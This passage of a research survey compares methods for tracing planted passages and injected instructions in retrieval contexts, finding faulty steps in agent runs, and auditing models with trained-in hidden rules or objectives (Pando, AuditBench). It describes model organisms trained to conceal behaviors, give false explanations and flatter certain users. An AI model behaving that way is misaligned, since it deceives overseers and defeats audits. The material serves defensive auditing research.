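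To confirm that the answer depends on the planted text, they generated answers with and without it. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer in 77 percent of cases with three planted copies and never without them. When they removed the five passages that their method ranked highest and generated again, the rate fell to 3 percent. On HotpotQA, a database test, the rate was 68 percent with the planted copies, 17 percent without them and 19 percent after the removal. Since the model gives some of these wrong answers even without the planted passages, up to a quarter of the wrong answers in the planted condition may not depend on them. In such cases, a faithful method could lose points for not marking the planted passages.

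### Removing passages and searching for them

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish passages that support a statement from passages that cause it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the document supports its statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. Their method, ContextCite, looks for causes. It is a version of LIME that leaves a random half of the sentences, on average, out of each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the probability $p(v)$ of the original response:

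$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution. Lasso fits the weights and pushes most of them to zero. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 random removals were enough in an example with 98 sentences. In tests with planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 percent of the time.

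Repeated copies are harder to find. If any one of five copies is enough to produce the wrong answer, leave-one-out scoring (occlusion applied to passages) misses all five. ContextCite can detect a copy's effect only in random subsets that omit the other four, which is one subset in 16.

Sampled Shapley values have a similar problem. In each random order, only the first copy added changes the answer. With five orders, an average of 3.4 of the five copies would therefore get credit, for a precision of about 0.67. Wang and colleagues measured 0.68 on MuSiQue with five orders and 0.95 with 20, but using 20 orders took 31 minutes per answer.

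TracLLM reduces this cost by scoring groups of passages. With 200 passages and five to find, it works as follows:

1. Split the passages into eight groups of 25 and score each group, for example by its Shapley value.
2. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Halve each remaining group and score the ten halves.
4. Repeat until each group is a single passage, which takes at most six rounds of scoring.

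TracLLM also changes how Shapley values are computed, averaging only the largest 20 percent of a passage's contributions. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, each helps the model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only when the other is already present, so averaging over all orders dilutes its score. TracLLM then takes the highest score from three methods: Shapley values, leave-one-out, and single-passage scoring, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the response.

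### Attention sinks and diluted attention

Both approaches run the model many times, but attention weights are available from a single run. The simplest attention score for a passage averages the weights from the response's tokens to the passage's tokens, over all heads and layers. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons this average is unreliable.

The first is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention, often punctuation such as periods. A few sinks receive most of the attention within a passage, and the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five largest token weights in each passage. A period has little meaning of its own, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses sinks to collect information about the surrounding sentence. If so, the weight on a period would reflect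 how much the model used that sentence.

The second is dilution. Attention weights sum to one, so all the tokens in a long input compete for the same total, and passages with the same effect compete most directly. For $m$ important tokens, the largest weight that any of them can receive satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}$$

where $q$ is the query vector, $d$ its dimension, and $\lambda$ the largest variance of the tokens' key vectors in any direction. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$, or 0.2 for five tokens. If the keys differ a lot, the limit approaches 1 and is uninformative. In an experiment that held the length of the context fixed, the largest weight on a planted token fell steadily as the number of planted passages rose.

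To reduce this competition, AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets, each with 40 percent of the passages, and averages the scores. If five copies are planted, a subset contains two of them on average, and fewer unrelated passages than the full set.

AT2, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns a weight for each attention head, does not directly correct for either problem. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of one run.

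### Precision, recall and cost

The table combines results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted copies or passages. Each method returns five passages. On HotpotQA, precision and recall are equal. The chance values assume that five passages are chosen at random.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | Seconds | HotpotQA, precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.04 | – | 0.10 | – |
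| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Single passage | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

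AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the maximum, because each method returns only five passages and there are about six to find when planted sentences that cross the boundary between two passages are counted in both. Gradients do no better than chance on MuSiQue. AT2 beats average attention on MuSiQue but does worse on HotpotQA, perhaps because the heads that matter differ between tasks. The same research group developed TracLLM and AttnTrace and ran these comparisons.

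Each planted copy in the MuSiQue test is enough on its own to produce the wrong answer, so single-passage scoring matches TracLLM there, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. When Wang and colleagues planted two passages that produce the wrong answer only when both are present, single-passage scoring found 14 percent of them and TracLLM found 95 percent. AttnTrace found 98 percent in a similar test.

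In these tests, the planted instruction and the response both contain the wrong answer, so a text search for the response's key words would probably find most of the planted passages without using the model. The comparison doesn't include a text-search baseline, which would help show how much of each score reflects what the model relied on.

Users can't read GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read the context and GPT-5's answer, and used Llama's attention instead. With three planted copies, this method found 92 percent of the planted passages. Removing the five highest-ranked passages lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong answers from 60 percent to zero, which confirms that the wrong answers depended on those passages. But a stand-in model is likely to work best when the cause would affect any model, as a direct instruction does. *AttriBoT* (2024) finds that smaller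 stand-ins give attributions less faithful to the target model.

Asking the model to cite its own sources takes little computation but is less reliable. GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 0.88 on HotpotQA, higher than TracLLM's 0.80, but their precision fell to 0.55 when the planted passages also contained instructions about citation.

### One example that settles the rule

A prompt can also teach a model a task through worked examples, which is called in-context learning. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) plants a single decisive example in such a prompt. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. The decisive example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to "i",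 and the explanation method being tested has to identify the decisive example.

They built five tasks of this kind, plus a simple recall task, and fine-tuned six models to solve them. They scored only questions that the model answered correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, a random choice finds the decisive one 10 percent of the time. A baseline that picks the example most similar in spelling to the question and its answer did fairly well, but the gradient norm often beat it.

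Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst. Attention weights generally did poorly. Gradient methods became less accurate on larger models but stayed about as accurate or improved with 50 or 100 examples. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better on larger models and worse with more examples.

Erasure, which hides one example at a time, did best overall but still missed many decisive examples. Ye and colleagues attribute this to default rules. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B gave the right answer without the decisive example and how often erasure ranked that example first.

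| The two possible rules | Right without it, first rule | Right without it, second rule | Erasure ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb form, or first word | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective present, or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the first task, the model defaults to the fixed-position rule unless an example contradicts it. When that rule is correct, which is half the time, the model doesn't need the decisive example, and erasure is arguably right not to mark it. A fairer test would score only questions where the default rule gives the wrong answer. Default rules can't fully explain the erasure scores, though, because the second and fourth tasks have defaults of similar strength but very different scores.

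All the methods did worse when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the add-or-multiply task, with a larger model, erasure ranked the decisive example first only 11.3 percent of the time and gave 82 percent of its attribution to the written reasoning. The reasoning already contains what the model learned from the example, so hiding the example afterward has little effect on the final answer.

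### Planting a fault in an agent's record

The same problem arises with agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call tools such as a web browser. An early mistake carries over into later steps, so removing it from the finished record does not undo its effects. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which several agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. At step 2, one agent downloaded a file with the wrong date. A small model given the record attributed the failure to a code error at step 6.

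The goal is to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang and colleagues label records in two ways. For injected faults, they start with a successful run, replace the action at a randomly chosen step with a corrupted one, and rerun the remaining steps. If the task now fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. For runs that failed on their own, a language model that knows the solution proposes a correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns the task from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the decisive error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled records from six agent systems.

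Both procedures assume that a changed outcome is due to the changed step, but agents can behave differently from run to run. If an agent fails one rerun in five by chance, one in five harmless changes would enter the dataset as decisive faults. In the replays, if each rerun has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by luck, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one lucky success in the first ten steps, which would place the label too early. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by drawing new versions of a step from the same agent and measuring the change in the distribution of outcomes. Replaying also takes a lot of computation, since testing every step of a 50-step run can mean executing 1,275 steps.

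A model that only reads the record takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their labeled records to produce one such model, AgenTracer-8B. The table shows how often each model identified the exact step at fault without access to the correct solution. Who&When is a separate benchmark of failed runs that people labeled.

| Records | Source of labels | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4 | AgenTracer-8B |
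|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Injection and replay | 1.2% | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| Mathematics | Injection and replay | 13.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| General agent tasks | Injection and replay | 15.3% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | People | 3.5% | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | People | 5.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |

AgenTracer-8B has a clear lead on records like those it trained on, but almost no lead on the human-labeled ones. The percentages for hand-crafted systems are consistent with a set of 58 records, so AgenTracer-8B got 12 answers right there and Claude Sonnet 4 got 11.

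The comparison has no random baseline, but *ReCast* (2026) provides one for Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. Random guessing picked the labeled step in 6 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the subset. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, picked it in 17 to 32 percent when it examined the records step by step.

Looser scores can hide this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, because one agent may take many steps. On the hand-crafted systems, Qwen3-8B named the right agent 39.5 percent of the time but the right step only 3.5 percent of the time. Some benchmarks also report accuracy within a few steps of the label, including TraceElephant, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced. In *DeFA* (2026), one step-by-step method names the exact step 27.2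 percent of the time on Who&When and a step within three of it 60.9 percent of the time. But in a ten-step record with the fault at a random position, a random guess lands within three steps 58 percent of the time.

### Injected faults and human labels

An experimenter who injects a fault knows where it is and can rerun the task to check that it matters. However, a corrupted action may stand out from the surrounding steps in a way that natural mistakes don't, so a model could learn to recognize tampering instead of tracing the failure. Metadata in the files can also reveal where the error was injected. *BLADE* (2026), which tests methods on both natural and injected failures, removes this metadata.

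Human labels cover natural mistakes, but they rest on a judgment about what would have happened if a step had gone differently. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), Who&When contains 184 failed runs by two agent systems using GPT-4o, each with one labeled step. But a run can have several acceptable answers, as *DeFA* notes for some records in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines annotations from multiple perspectives. Experimenters could check a human label by correcting the marked step and rerunning the task several times. If the success rate did not rise, either the label was wrong or the run contained another fault that was enough to make it fail.

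## Recovering a decision rule planted in a language model

A method for finding a planted passage succeeds if it locates the passage in the prompt. A rule trained into a model's weights is not in the prompt and applies to every input, so an auditor has to infer it from the model's decisions, explanations or internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much an auditor gains from access to the internals.

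### How Pando plants a rule

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numeric. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given its brand, year, price and so on. In the other two, it chooses a film or judges whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each model's rule is a random decision tree with a depth of one to four, where depth is the number of fields the tree tests. A policy model might answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. The other seven fields appear in every case but don't affect the answer.

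Zhong and colleagues trained each rule into Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, using 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings. They tested the models on a wording not used in training and kept only those that were right more than 95 percent of the time. They didn't put the rule in the prompt, because a tool could then succeed by simply reading it.

They also controlled what each model writes when someone asks for its reasons. One group of models learned to give a true explanation after each answer, naming the fields in the rule. Another learned only the answers. A third learned to give the right answer with a false explanation, taken from a second tree over entirely different fields. In this third group, the policy model above would cite the user's authorization, the user's trust score and the complexity of the request. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario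 and type of explanation, or 720 in total.

The agent that tries to recover the rule consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten cases with the planted model's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool on the same cases, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other cases. The accuracy score is the share of those cases on which its answer matches the planted model's. A second score, field F1, combines precision and recall for the fields that GPT-5.1's rule mentions, so a rule with the right fields can score well even if its thresholds are wrong.

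### The elicitation confounder

Even if an agent predicts a model's decisions better with a tool than from the ten cases alone, the agent may not have needed the tool, because asking the model might have revealed the same rule. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the labeled cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. With $\text{Acc}^\star$ as the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the listed information as well as $X$,

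$$0\le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the cases, the explanation and the new input.

For example, suppose the ten cases fit two rules equally well, "yes if the car is used" and "yes if it costs less than $50,000", and these rules disagree on half of all cars. The best predictor is right on every car where the rules agree and on half of the others, so its accuracy is 75 percent. A tool that reveals which field matters raises this to 100 percent. The mutual information is $\tfrac12\ln 2=0.35$, so the bound allows a gain of up to 42 percentage points, and the actual gain is 25. But if the model truthfully answers "because it is used" when asked, the explanation already determines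 the rule, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve the accuracy.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. Its accuracy therefore can't rise by more than the tool's output shifts the probability of a "yes" on average. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average shift to the square root of half the information gained.

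The bound applies to perfect predictors, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool that adds no new information could still improve GPT-5.1's predictions by highlighting a pattern in the ten cases that the model would otherwise fail to use.

### The tools

The simplest way to get an explanation is prefilling, a black-box method that starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue for ten tokens. One white-box method uses gradients. Pando takes the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up the gradient norms of the tokens in each field.

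Relevance patching, or RelP, changes how the gradient is calculated. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it as a fast substitute for activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from a second prompt and measures how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. An older shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_n$:

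$$\hat c(n)=\mathbb E\left[\bigl(n(x_{\text{patch}})-n(x_{\text{original}})\bigr)^{T}\rho_n\right]$$

$n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$, and the average is over pairs of prompts. The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalization step. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP splits the credit equally. For example, if the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Gradient times input gives each signal 6, for a total of 12, while RelP gives each signal 3.

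Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences in which a language model has to work out who received an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Pando uses RelP's altered backward pass to score the input tokens, which doesn't require a second prompt.

The logit lens converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for tokens, using the matrix that normally produces the final output. The agent sees the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each layer. A sparse autoencoder represents the internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an automatically written description, such as "car brand and model information". Circuit tracing links similar features into a graph that runs from the input tokens to the answer. Each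 link has a weight that measures how strongly one feature raises or lowers the next.

These tools gave different kinds of output for one language model whose planted rule was to say "yes" to used cars. The example was a used BMW. RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), with price close behind (6.82). By layer 12 of 26, the top token in the logit lens was "yes", which is the answer, not the reason for it. In the last layer, the sparse autoencoder feature with the largest attribution had the description "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

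### Accuracy and field recovery

The table shows averages over all depths and scenarios, with 240 models for each type of explanation. Tree voting is a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten cases, and takes a vote among the rest. It doesn't use the model's internals or explanations.

| Information beyond the ten cases | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | Field F1, no explanation | Field F1, true | Field F1, false |
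|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
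| Tree voting, without GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

When models explain themselves truthfully, asking them works best. RelP's gain over the ten cases alone is largest for these models, at 6.4 points, but asking gains 8.8. Without the asking baseline, RelP would have looked more necessary than it was. However, the agents with white-box tools didn't see the model's explanation, so the table compares each tool with the explanation and doesn't measure what the tool would add to it, which is the quantity in the bound.

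When explanations are absent or false, gradients and RelP add about 3 to 5 points, with RelP adding more than gradients. The 90 percent confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the smaller gain from plain gradients is less certain. Every agent saw the same cases, which makes the comparison fairer. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing range from 2.3 points below the ten cases alone to 0.5 above. Zhong and colleagues tried several other ways of selecting sparse autoencoder features, and none helped.

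False explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. Agents that read them mentioned the false fields somewhat more often than chance (21.8 percent compared with 15.2 percent). Agents with RelP showed no significant bias toward those fields.

Tree voting uses no information from inside the model, though it has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree. For models with false explanations, it comes within 0.2 points of RelP and beats plain gradients. Some of the accuracy gained from gradients may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use the ten cases better. The evidence from field recovery is stronger, since RelP's F1 is 5 to 10 points above tree voting's. However, the two scores use different rules for deciding which fields count as named.

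Better field recovery doesn't always lead to better predictions. For models trained without explanations, RelP beats the ten cases alone on field F1 by 6.1 points at depth one and by 22.7 at depth four. But its accuracy at depth four is 60.8 percent, compared with 57.2 for the cases alone. A depth-four tree has 16 endpoints, each with its own answer, so ten cases leave at least six unseen, and an agent that knows the right four fields still has to guess the model's answers at those endpoints.

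GPT-5.1 also failed to use some of what the tools showed. With RelP at depth four, 81 percent of the fields it named were correct, but it named only 46 percent of the fields it should have. The prompt asked for a concise rule, which may have led it to leave fields out.

To see if a better agent could get more from the same cases, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, try 78 variants over 25.5 hours. The best one combined RelP with the model's own explanations and simple candidate rules computed from the ten cases, but it was only 0.8 to 2 points more accurate than RelP alone. In one run on a depth-three rule, the three fields with the highest attributions were the right ones, but GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only two of them and was 75 percent accurate.

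### Decision relevance and task representation

A tool can give a field a high score for reasons unrelated to the planted rule. For example, the logit lens might rank the word "price" highly in every language model with a rule about cars, because text about cars often mentions price. Zhong and colleagues chose the fields in each rule at random, so a score that depends only on which field is being scored can't help an auditor recover the rule. They distinguish task representation, which is information about the fields and their values, from decision relevance, which is whether a field is part of the rule.

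To separate the two, they took each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models and measured how much of the variance three factors explain. They started with which field it is, then added the field's value, and finally whether the rule uses the field. The last two columns of the table show how much more variance each added factor explains.

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
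|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favoring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

More than half the variation in RelP's scores reflects whether the rule uses the field, while almost half the variation in the logit lens scores reflects which field it is. This could explain the accuracy results, since the logit lens mostly shows what the case is about, which the agent can already read in the input.

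The sparse autoencoder results are harder to interpret because a field's score depends on how many active features have descriptions that mention it. For the version ranked by gradient, descriptions mentioned a given field only 0.2 to 0.3 times on average, so the near-zero values in the last row may reflect poor descriptions as much as a lack of information in the features. The analysis doesn't include circuit tracing.

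In a second analysis, covering all ten fields, Zhong and colleagues measured how well each tool's score for a field distinguishes models that use the field from models that don't. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for gradients. It was 0.50 for the logit lens and at most 0.51 for the sparse autoencoders.

This comparison is easier than an auditor's because it compares the same field across models, while an auditor has one model and must compare different fields. With plain gradients, price has an average score of 45.6 in models that ignore it, while color averages 25.8 in models that use it. An auditor who picked the highest scores could wrongly choose price over color. With RelP, price averages 7.3 and color 10.0, which is the right order and may be part of why RelP recovers fields better. The variance table leaves out this source of error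 because it covers only two-valued fields and price is numeric.

Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar problem with circuits, the sets of internal components that a model needs for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they disabled the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that an attribution method had identified as important for one task. When the method was a version of integrated gradients, this lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling the components identified for other tasks. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the components were important for every task, so finding them revealed little about any particular one. The two methods' scores also correlated at only 0.36, so RelP's success in finding input fields doesn't show that it finds the right components inside a model.

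### Limits of the benchmark

In a recap of *Pando*, one of the researchers reports trusting the negative results more than the positive ones. Each field corresponds to particular words in the input, which suits methods that score words. In a real audit, the cause might be a tone, an implication or a combination of facts that no single word expresses.

The negative results also have limits. Zhong and colleagues took the sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing features from the original Gemma model without retraining them on the planted models, so they may miss features that the new training created. To keep the planted models closer to the original, the team tried mixing ordinary text into the training data for car models of depth one to three, and concluded that this didn't help the other tools. But the logit lens reached 82.8 percent with web text, compared with 78.4 percent with the ten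 cases alone, a gain about as large as RelP's in the main results. This gain may be noise, because with instruction-following text the logit lens scored 1.1 points lower than with the cases alone.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give another reason to be cautious about the logit lens result. They examined 80 of the released car models that had no explanation training and found that chat quality had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's. A language model judge could tell samples of the planted models' mathematical reasoning from the original's about 77 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Planting the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced both kinds of damage.

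The logit lens improved most on models whose general abilities recovered most. For one depth-three rule that depended heavily on the car's brand, the lens's accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent, and brand names moved toward the top of its output in cases where the brand was decisive. This correlation across models suggests that a tool's score depends partly on how the experimenter planted the rule, but it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten cases alone on the retrained models.

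Wang and colleagues also found that depth overstates how complicated many rules are. In 10 of 20 depth-two models, a single field was enough to reproduce every answer because the random answers at the tree's endpoints made the other field irrelevant. Field F1 largely avoids this problem because Zhong and colleagues counted only fields that change the output. But average accuracy includes many rules that are easier than their depth suggests.

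A single audit can also be far less accurate than average. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on the same depth-three model and the same ten cases, and its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 percent. Almost every run produced a different rule, and none was fully correct. On a depth-one model, all five runs found the planted rule. An auditor could run the agent several times and treat disagreement as a warning, though agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct answer.

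The limit of ten cases is the most artificial part of the design. RelP's lead over the cases alone is about 10 points when the agent sees only three cases, and it shrinks as the number grows. The agent also can't choose its cases. Zhong and colleagues established which fields matter by changing one at a time and checking whether the output changed. An auditor who could query the model freely could do the same without any white-box tool. This requires a list of fields to vary, which Pando provides but an auditor of a general-purpose chat model would not have.

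## Finding a hidden behavior planted in a language model

An auditor of a chat model has no list of fields like Pando's, so the search is much wider. The model might flatter every user, favor one country in policy discussions, or cheat on programming tests it can't pass, and it might do so only in situations that nobody has tried. The auditor wants to know what the model tends to do. A ground-truth mask can't represent a tendency, because it only marks which parts of one input led to one output. The correct answer is therefore a written description of the behavior, and a person or another language model has to judge whether the auditor's description matches it.

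### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues introduced the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. A model deliberately trained to have a known behavior is called a model organism. This one's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, whose active features gave clues to the objective.

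A team can play such a game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Comparing ten tools on 50 models would take hundreds of teams. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the people with autonomous agents, which can start afresh each time, but the agents had only a handful of models to investigate.

### The AuditBench models and tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set by planting 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others need a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

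They planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant, PRISM-4, that has the behavior, and was later given a prompt identifying it as PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models described their behavior when asked, which would make an audit too easy, so a second round of training taught them not to. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The other used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from bad examples as well as good ones and suppressed disclosure more strongly. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting and two ways of discouraging disclosure gave 56 models.

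The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions and succeeds if a judge finds that any of them describes the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With ten predictions, the agent could succeed by guessing common faults such as flattery, so running it on the original Llama would help show how often generic guesses succeed.

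Three black-box tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each tool also has an assisted version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

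The white-box tools include the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which Pando also tested. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it generates text. To make an "honesty" vector, for example, the experimenter subtracts the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one.

An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the first model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At each placeholder, they add an activation $v_i$ from the model under investigation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$, after scaling it to the same length:

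$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, makes yes-or-no judgments about texts, or predicts the words before or after a given activation. Although it never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, it can recover some of what fine-tuning added. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method.

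*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which wouldn't help an auditor who can already read it. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the prompt.

### Success by tool and training method

The table shows how often the agent succeeded across all 56 models.

| Tool added to chat | Success |
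|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled answers were the strongest white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little.

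The success rates behind these averages differ widely by training method. With assisted text completion, the agent succeeded on 87 percent of runs with document-trained models when the second round used supervised fine-tuning, and on 83 percent when it used KTO. The overall rate of 58 percent therefore implies a rate of only about 31 percent on transcript-trained models. This is probably because the training documents describe the behavior, so a model continuing raw text may produce a similar document containing the answer. Auditors of ordinary models can't count on the training data to include a description of the model's faults.

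How much white-box tools help also depends on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, success rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent when averaged over five white-box tools. On transcript-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, the average changed by less than a point, and on KTO models it was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. The hardest models were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, and no tool raised success on them by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only document-trained models that had supervised fine-tuning would have made white-box tools look useful in general.

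### The gap between a tool and an agent that uses it

Running the full agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of tool outputs and made ten predictions. In another, a judge who knew the planted behavior decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

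In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions use these tools for the agent, which may be why they scored so much higher.

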